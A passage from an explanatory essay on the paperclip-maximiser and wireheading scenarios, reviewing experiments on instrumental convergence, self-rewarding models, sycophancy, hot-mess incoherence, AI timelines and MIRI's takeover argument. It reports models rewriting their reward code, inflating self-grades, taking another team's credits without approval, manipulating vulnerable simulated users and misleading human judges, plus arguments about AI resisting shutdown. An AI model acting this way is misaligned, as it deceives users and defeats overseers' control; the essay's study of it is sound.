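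Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same tasks to follow one model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies from many stages. The model first learned from example answers, then from preferences between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem. If optimising for any objective encourages instrumental goals, the rate should have risen as reinforcement learning continued.

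The share of answers that GPT-4o judged to show instrumental behaviour rose from 25.0 per cent after the training on examples to 46.1 per cent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. For a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the first and last of these stages.

The exact figures deserve little weight. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, and two judges choosing at random between two options would agree on half. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the model had learned to reason for longer by the end, it may sometimes have run out of space before proposing anything. Still, the results don't support a steady rise. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for one correct answer gives a model little reason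 to gather resources or resist shutdown.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid staged scenarios. They gave ten models seven ordinary office computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the model can either scale down services and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

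The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the number from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the models had permission to take the shortcut, they took it more often if it was useful, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and the difference was 7.6 percentage points.

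The models' use of the shortcut looks much less like the stronger versions of the thesis. When the official route was blocked and 500 credits were still missing, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and said that finance would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule to get a resource, but it took only what the job required, whereas a linear paperclip maximiser would have had a reason to take everything. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. However, the jobs they tested were short, and a model given a job lasting months might have more use for a reserve.

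### Models that set their own reward

A wireheading machine skips the job and goes straight to the reward, unlike one that takes another team's credits to get the job done. Developers have made wireheading easier by letting models grade their own work during training, which saves the expense of human judges. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026; first posted November 2025) tests what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward.

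Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1. If the model can always award itself 1, doing so earns at least 1 − r more per step than honest work. This holds however much the model values future rewards, because awarding itself 1 now doesn't stop it from doing the same later.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade set the reward.

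In the third arrangement, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. With the outside measure, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was widest for summaries, at 0.92, and only 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the answers right.

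The result is partly unsurprising, since nothing in the third arrangement rewarded accuracy. The second arrangement is more informative, because the models there overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even though they gained nothing by it. This suggests that roughly three fifths of the inflation in the third arrangement was overconfidence and the rest was due to the reward. It's a stretch to call this seizing the reward, because the experimenters had given the models control of it.

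In an earlier Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model rewrote that code in only 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 700, but nobody had taught it to do so. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. o3 did something similar without such training when it disabled the step that its timer relied on.

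Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a visible payoff, such as a balance or a performance dashboard, and sacrifice the real task to raise it. The model continued to do this in kinds of task that were not in its training. This is a step towards Bostrom's machine, which values its reward signal for its own sake, but the model could not stop anyone from removing the display.

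### When the reward comes from people

If the reward is a person's approval, a system can raise it by doing better work or by changing what the person thinks of the work. Flattery is a mild form of the second method, and human wireheading is the extreme form.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which made it fawn on its users. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released it even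 though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

This is an unusually clear case of a proxy failing in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Users in the trial liked the flattering version, so more data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Public ridicule exposed it, mostly from people reading other people's conversations. Victims of human wireheading would have no such outsiders to tell them what had happened.

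*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) took the training further than OpenAI had. The researchers trained small models on feedback from simulated users in roles such as therapist and booking assistant, and the models learned to manipulate the users. For example, a therapy chatbot encouraged a user with a drug problem to take the drug, because that user would rate the answer highly. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else properly, so a random sample of conversations would have shown very little wrong.

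These users were language models, and the experimenters had set how gullible they were. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used real people, who had a few minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training on human approval made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

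In all three cases, training raised people's approval without producing what the approval was supposed to measure. This could happen without a model planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever behaviour wins approval. The effects were far weaker than an electrode's. People could still notice the flattery, take longer over their judgements or close the program, and no model in these experiments was given the power to prevent that.

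### Steady error or a hot mess

A machine would have to pursue the same wrong goal for a very long time to fill the world with paperclips. In a blog post, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the story assumes an AI that is "supercoherent" as well as superintelligent. People are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they are often a "hot mess", with inconsistent aims that change over time. AI systems may fail in the same way.

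In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts, using the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

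Suppose a model writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If it passes nine times in ten, its average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of the two, 0.09 / 0.10, which is 0.9. If the model passes only one time in ten, the squared bias is 0.81, the variance is still 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 0.1. For a single pass-or-fail test, the measure always equals the pass rate, so a model looks more coherent the more often it fails, whatever the reason for the failures.

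Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. On the software repairs, o4-mini started out the most incoherent. O3-mini started out the least incoherent, but its incoherence rose most steeply. When asked the same question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

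Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for almost any of them.

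Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and, if anything, slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned what point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

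RobertM, a LessWrong writer, argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherence" is misleading. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would be almost perfectly incoherent by this measure but would hardly ever go wrong. He was not reassured that such a model wouldn't pursue a goal of its own. He also noted that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger.

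Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He replied that a model like RobertM's would be in "a much better position" because any goal it hadn't been trained to pursue would vary from one run to the next. On size, he said that more intelligent systems made less coherent errors in two of three settings. But one of those was the experiment with small networks, and the other was a survey of people's opinions about animals, organisations and AI models. RobertM's reading is the better one for actual language models. A co-author agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was closer to the consistency of errors across repeated attempts.

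The models in the study date from the summer of 2025, and later work on stronger ones has used different measures. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studied how agents respond to errors in their environment. Many drifted from their task into unguided exploration, some of it unsafe, which looks much more like a hot mess than a paperclip maximiser. This drift occurred in 164 of the 208 combinations of model, software and behaviour that the researchers tested.

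Vaid's agents are harder to classify. They cheated 7 per cent of the time alone and 94 per cent of the time after seeing a cheat accepted. If those rates held for each problem separately, the error-incoherence of their cheating would be 0.93 alone and 0.06 after seeing the accepted cheat. With no change to its training, the same model would fail incoherently on its own but consistently pursue the wrong result in a team. Whether failures are coherent seems to depend on the situation as well as the system, and a clear reward for the wrong thing makes them more coherent.

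Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from the model's failure to learn its training objective and a part that comes from the objective's failure to match what people intended. They believe the second part was close to zero in their tests, because the questions had correct answers. When the objective is badly specified, they expect the second part to dominate as models improve, because a better model has less variance and learns its objective more exactly. In their summary of the work, they call the paperclip maximiser the classic case of coherent misalignment and conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and misspecified goals. Their doubts about coherence apply mainly to Yudkowsky's version of the story, in which training produces a goal that nobody chose, and much less to the factory version, in which somebody asked for paperclips.

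## Why both scenarios are called long-term risks

The models in these experiments didn't control a steelworks or an operating theatre, so their failures did little damage. The classic scenarios require much more than a flawed objective, which is the main reason people class them as long-term risks. "Long-term" can mean that a danger is many years away, or that it depends on capabilities that don't yet exist. The two often go together, but a dam that will crack in sixty years is a distant danger that involves no new technology, while a virus that a laboratory expects to finish engineering next spring is only months away even though it doesn't exist yet.

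### What each scenario requires

To turn the Earth into paperclips, a machine needs enough power to defeat all opposition and a way to convert almost any matter into paperclips or paperclip factories. The world's steelworks produce just under two billion tonnes a year, and at that rate they would take about three trillion years to produce the mass of the Earth. The scenario therefore depends on factories that build more factories. Starting from the current output of steel, the job would take about 42 years if output doubled every year, or about seven weeks if it doubled every day. The starting size makes little difference, since a machine that began with a thousandth of the world's steelworks would need only ten more doublings.

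Human wireheading takes far less matter than the paperclip scenario, but the machine needs access to most people's brains. It also has to produce liking as well as wanting, which neuroscientists don't yet know how to do reliably. If an implant took four hours to fit, a million surgical robots working round the clock would need about three years and eight months to operate on eight billion people, even if nobody resisted. Most people would resist, so the machine would also need overwhelming force or extraordinary powers of persuasion.

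A superintelligence could invent all of this equipment. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom listed technologies that the first superintelligence would probably develop quickly, starting with mature molecular manufacturing, which means building things molecule by molecule. He expected this to lead to weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, self-copying space probes, and fine control of human mood. That list covers nearly everything the two scenarios require. If he was right, a machine that does research far better than people would supply most of the missing capabilities. The timing then depends on when somebody builds such a machine and how long it takes to turn its designs into working equipment.

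Bostrom accepted that superintelligence might take much longer than a few decades, but saw "no good ground for assigning a negligible probability" to its arrival within the lifetime of some people then alive. This is a weak claim, since a baby born in 2003 could easily live to 2090. He added that even a small chance of an early arrival would deserve serious thought because so much was at stake.

Milder versions of both stories require much less:

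| What happens | What the machine needs | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth becomes paperclips | Power over all opposition; factories that copy themselves | No |
| A firm goes bankrupt buying steel for unwanted paperclips | Authority to place orders | Yes |
| Electrodes keep everyone in bliss | Power over nearly everyone; automated brain surgery | No |
| Heroin keeps everyone content | Power over nearly everyone; automated nursing | Only the heroin |
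| A chatbot flatters users because they reward it | A large audience | Yes |

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". This version of the wireheading scenario replaces advanced neuroscience with concrete and an old drug, but the AI would still need enough power to get everyone into the coffins. The scenario is therefore easier to construct without advanced technology than without a powerful AI.

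That power might not require superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. For example, a system far better than people at breaking into computers might do enormous harm even if it were poor at most other things.

### Mars and the office cleaner

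Andrew Ng, an AI researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reason for leaving such dangers to later generations. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working to prevent overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how anyone could work on it productively now. He saw no realistic path from existing software to the danger, and expected human-level AI to need significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about jobs, and two years later he was still making the Mars comparison and thought the hype about evil AI was covering up job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

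Ng's remarks about evil and sentience don't apply to either scenario, because neither machine has to be malicious or conscious. His point about productive work was stronger, because in 2015 researchers who wanted to study how a powerful general-purpose system pursues a flawed objective had no such system.

Brundage replied to sceptics of this kind that highly intelligent AI may well be decades away, but making it safe could be hard enough to justify starting now. If the danger is forty years off and the solution takes thirty, work has to start within ten years. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) recount this exchange in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* and conclude that the real disagreement was over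 how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that researchers could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to produce needlessly speculative discussions. They used a fictional office-cleaning robot instead. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. A robot rewarded only for moving a box might knock over a vase in its way.

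Both kinds of failure appear here on a small scale. The robot's objective gives the vase no value, just as the paperclip maximiser's objective gives humanity none. The robot that blinds itself is close to machine wireheading, and Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a more general form of that problem. Researchers could test such failures in ordinary experiments, and Amodei helped publish the boat example later that year.

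The example of the broken vase doesn't show what could happen with a powerful machine, but Amodei and colleagues expected the same problems to matter more as AI took on more important work. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up how advanced the AI is with how far off, how certain and how extreme its effects are. Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues as those society already faces, but long-term ones as those that require much more advanced AI. Mixing these up makes some combinations easy to overlook, such as an algorithm in use today that might entrench inequality for generations. The two classic scenarios involve advanced AI, uncertain predictions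 and extreme harm. These features don't determine when the scenarios might happen, but they make it easy to see why people came to think of them as distant.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) warns that the perceived split between near-term and long-term work could become self-fulfilling. People who study present harms and people who study future ones may stop learning from each other if they see themselves as rivals. Chatbots that flatter their users, for example, ought to interest both groups.

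### What researchers have predicted

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI for more than fifty years. In a 1972 poll at a London lecture series, described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents thought it would take at least fifty years. Later surveys asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom reported one of these in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported another. The other surveys cited below are reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

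| Survey carried out | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The definitions differ slightly, so small changes in the estimate mean little. The estimate barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in just over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, but the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. On the task question, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability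 for a given year put it 34 years away.

The same survey asked about specification failure, using Russell's warning that an advanced machine will do what people literally ask for, even if they wanted something else. Of those who answered, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents took the danger much more seriously than Ng had, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

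### Where the forecasts went wrong

Mathematics has provided the clearest test. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. A year later, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

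In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Bostrom's imaginary AI dismantled the Solar System to work on the same problem.

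Todd, who had expected fast progress, had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He also found that most forecasters had underestimated progress on other tests, and that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most. The leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

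The expert panel still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, to take decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and named 2050 as the median year if that happened. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039.

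Other groups expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey in which forecasters gave a median estimate of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all had brought their estimates forward in recent years, although none seems especially reliable.

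### What AI companies expect

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Shane Legg, another co-founder, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding milestone, before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

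These people see unreleased models, but they also need to sell products and impress investors. If Hassabis's forecast is as accurate as the six-month predictions Todd checked, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. That range is rough, because accuracy on short forecasts may not carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, but it may matter more for these two scenarios than any date for AGI, because in Bostrom's account the missing technology comes from a machine that does research, whether or not it can do everything else.

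Evan Hubinger, whose work introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment, now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His figure covers every way this might happen, not just a paperclip maximiser. It may not apply to human wireheading, which might not kill anyone.

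Most experts give much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2050 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 2100 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

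Hubinger's probability of total extinction within ten years is therefore at least as high as the median expert's probability of a smaller catastrophe by the end of the century, even when that expert assumes rapid progress. Nobody can check either figure against past cases. Concern about the pace of development has spread well beyond Anthropic. In 2023, 35 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

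### The best case for slow progress

A sceptic can accept all of AI's recent results in mathematics and still expect the classic scenarios to remain far off. Checking a proof takes only computation, but a molecular factory or a brain implant has to work in the physical world, so someone must build the equipment, run the experiments, wait for the results and repair whatever breaks.

Suppose that a new technology takes twenty years to develop, with ten years of thinking and ten of building and testing. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under four days, but the project would still take ten years. Further gains in intelligence would save only hours unless they also shortened the physical work. They probably would shorten it somewhat, since better designs need fewer tests and a machine could run many tests at once. If the building and testing took two years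 instead of ten, the whole project would take about two years. For these scenarios, it therefore matters much more how far intelligence can replace experiments than how fast a machine can prove theorems.

The expert panel's definition of AGI leaves this question open, because it covers only non-physical work. A system could meet the definition without being able to fit a pipe or implant an electrode. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and says forecasters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Economic evidence so far supports the sceptics. Todd acknowledges that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

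Research itself may also be harder to accelerate than Bostrom supposed. Brundage reports three doubts from 2014 and 2015:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to race ahead of the world.
- Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster.
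- The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the difficulty of problems might grow so steeply that machines hit a wall, which might also explain why whales, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

Bengio has since joined those warning that AI could threaten human survival, as Grace and colleagues note. Progress since 2024 has been faster than most people expected, which is evidence against a stall near the human level, at least in mathematics. But progress could still stall later, and even Hassabis's company still has technical limits to overcome, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). Hanson's argument has held up better, because several companies have stayed close together at the frontier. If that continues, no single machine would gain the unrivalled position that the full paperclip scenario requires.

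Physical delays would also give people time to notice and respond, but only if they could tell that something was wrong. A machine that waited for a better opportunity could use the delay to gain people's trust, and it might have human workers build much of what it needed. A delay of ten or twenty years would also be far shorter than Ng's hundreds of years.

### Which reasons still hold

Both scenarios remain long-term in the sense that no machine can yet defeat all human opposition, turn rock into self-copying factories or operate on the brains of an unwilling population. Armstrong's heroin drips would be long-term in the same sense, despite their simple technology.

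Expected timing is a much weaker reason for calling these scenarios long-term. Centuries now look like a poor guess for human-level AI, and forecasters who say 2050 have to explain why they would be right about general intelligence when so many researchers were wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. It is still reasonable to expect the physical technology to take decades, because recent progress in AI tells us much less about that. But this estimate is for technology that could affect the whole planet, and a machine would need far less equipment to ruin a company or a power grid.

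Ng's claim that nobody could work productively on the problem has held up least well. Researchers can now watch language models exploit tests, inflate their own rewards and manipulate simulated users, and they can try out remedies. These models differ in important ways from the imagined superintelligences, but researchers can learn far more from them than Ng's comparison to an empty planet suggests.

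Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second development would bring much closer the capability that Bostrom's whole list depends on, though neither would show that anyone had built a paperclip maximiser.

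## Whether they should be the main threat model for the coming decades

A threat model describes how harm might come about, so that people can decide what to guard against. A bank, for example, buys thick glass if it expects armed robbers and hires auditors if it expects its clerks to steal. Taken literally, the two classic scenarios are poor threat models. Almost nobody forecasts that a paperclip-making AI will consume the Earth or that an AI told to make people happy will wire up the pleasure centres of eight billion brains, so a rule against giving a superintelligence either objective would do little to protect people.

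Many people do believe the more general claim, which both stories illustrate, that a system much more powerful than people would displace them if it pursued any goal that left out what they need. Whether this should be the main worry for the next few decades depends on how likely such a system is, and on what else might go wrong first.

### The case for the general claim

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the current version of the case. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue it at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

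MIRI argues that customers want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, and that companies are trying to build it. Such projects keep running into obstacles, so a system has to keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. The chess program Stockfish does this when an opponent spoils its plan, and it always plays to win even though it has no feelings about winning. MIRI worries that a system persistent enough to work around a broken server would also work around a person who wants to switch it off.

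Training gives developers poor control over which goal the system persists in pursuing. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals, and they can check only its behaviour. Teaching a tiger not to bite doesn't make it care whether its trainer lives. Similarly, evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, but they acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food appeared.

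MIRI therefore considers inner misalignment the more basic problem. It doesn't expect a Midas-style disaster, because developers are "extremely far from being able to metaphorically 'make wishes'" with a superintelligence. This view counts against both scenarios, in which the machine faithfully pursues what somebody asked for. If training can't reliably instil even a crude human goal such as pleasure, deliberately bringing about a world of wireheaded people is nearly as hard as bringing about a utopia.

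For MIRI, though, the exact goal hardly matters. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, compares AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. MIRI sees the danger as indifference rather than malice. A superintelligence might even kill people without wanting anything they have, since MIRI thinks the waste heat from fast-growing machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

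The economic principle of comparative advantage offers some hope, because even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading. People stopped feeding horses in exchange for work once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus animals into glue. If the land that feeds one worker could instead power computers that do the work of a thousand, a machine whose only goal was output would have no reason to keep the worker.

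Finally, there may be no second attempt. If each safety method works nine times in ten, engineers who can try three independent methods in turn will fail once in a thousand times, but engineers whose first failure is fatal will fail once in ten. Developers have so far improved AI by letting it fail and then fixing it. MIRI argues that they can't do this with a system able to take over, and that tests on weaker systems reveal little about how a system would behave once it had that power.

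MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't intervene soon. An estimate that high requires great confidence in every step of the argument. Suppose there are four steps: somebody builds a superintelligence, it pursues goals persistently, the goals are badly wrong, and people can't stop it. For the total to reach 90 per cent, each step must be about 97 per cent likely given the ones before. At 80 per cent each, the total is 41 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is about 6 per cent. Even a 6 per cent chance would justify a great deal of effort, but extinction wouldn't be the expected outcome.

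### One goal or a hundred

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the second of those steps in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, but he still takes the risks of AI seriously. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thinks a security official might well call this the worst threat to the country in a century.

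Amodei thinks pessimists wrongly assume that an AI model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated, he writes, because they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from the text they learn from. He expects any trouble to have messier causes. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, conclude on moral grounds that humanity should be wiped out, or settle into a persona that seeks power.

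Yudkowsky, quoted by a commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, answers that he never assumed a single goal. He says he used one because it makes the mechanics easier to explain, and that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would have the same effect as one whose only goal is to make paperclips.

A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose a machine's utility is p/(p + 10⁹) + s/(s + 10¹⁵), where p and s are the numbers of paperclips and staples, each weighing a gram. Both terms level off, but the staples term does so much later. If the machine can divide the whole mass of the Earth between them, its utility is highest when one more gram of either would add the same amount. At that point it has about a thousand times as many staples as paperclips, so it turns 99.9 per cent of the planet into staples even though both of its goals level off.

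The other 0.1 per cent matters too. A thousandth of the Earth's mass is about four times the mass of the oceans. If the machine used that share to help people live well, it could support a great many of them, provided it counted a habitable place to live as part of living well. Yudkowsky's hundred goals are therefore as bad as one only if none of them is a reasonably accurate concern for people. Amodei says models inherit humanlike motives, which could include such a concern. If the inherited concern were slightly wrong, so that the machine valued nothing about people except their pleasure, it might use its thousandth to wirehead them.

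The calculation also assumes a maximiser. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this assumption isn't essential, because power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict. He thinks a machine guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that it should have more power. In his view, today's complicated personalities are a way of coping with limitations and will disappear as the limitations do. He compares this to what happens when people become extremely good at something.

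The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A chess champion plays closer to optimal chess than a beginner, but still cares about family, money and food. Getting better at choosing moves doesn't remove a player's other values. A better reply to Amodei is that his evidence comes from models too weak to take over anything, so it can't show what a stronger one would do. But the evidence for pessimism has the same limitation, since every recorded case of cheating or sabotage also comes from those models.

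The danger a model poses may depend more on how it was trained than on how capable it is. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) attributes the humanlike goals of language models to their training on human writing. It is hard to imagine such a model counting paperclips for ever. But developers now add a second stage of training, which rewards chains of reasoning that reach a correct answer by any route. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games superbly and often strangely. The more a model's abilities come from this second stage, the less reassuring its training on human writing is. This fits METR's finding that o3 understood what users wanted and cheated anyway.

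### How exact the goal has to be

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants more of MIRI's case than Amodei does. He thinks it quite plausible that current methods leave AI with strange, inhuman motives. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that if a machine optimised the world very hard for slightly wrong values, the result would be almost worthless. But he sees this as a problem only for an AI to which people hand over the future. Yudkowsky calls such a machine a sovereign, and its values would have to be exactly right because it would accept no correction. Carlsmith would settle for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue" in ways such as resisting shutdown.

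Carlsmith explains the difference with pictures of cats. A program that sorts photographs only needs a concept of a cat that works on the photographs it is given. If it had to produce the most catlike image possible, it would in effect search for flaws in that concept, as the smile-maximising machine did when it arrived at molecular smileys. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like sorting. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI could still be safe if it never met those cases, or if schmonesty led it to do something odd but harmless in them.

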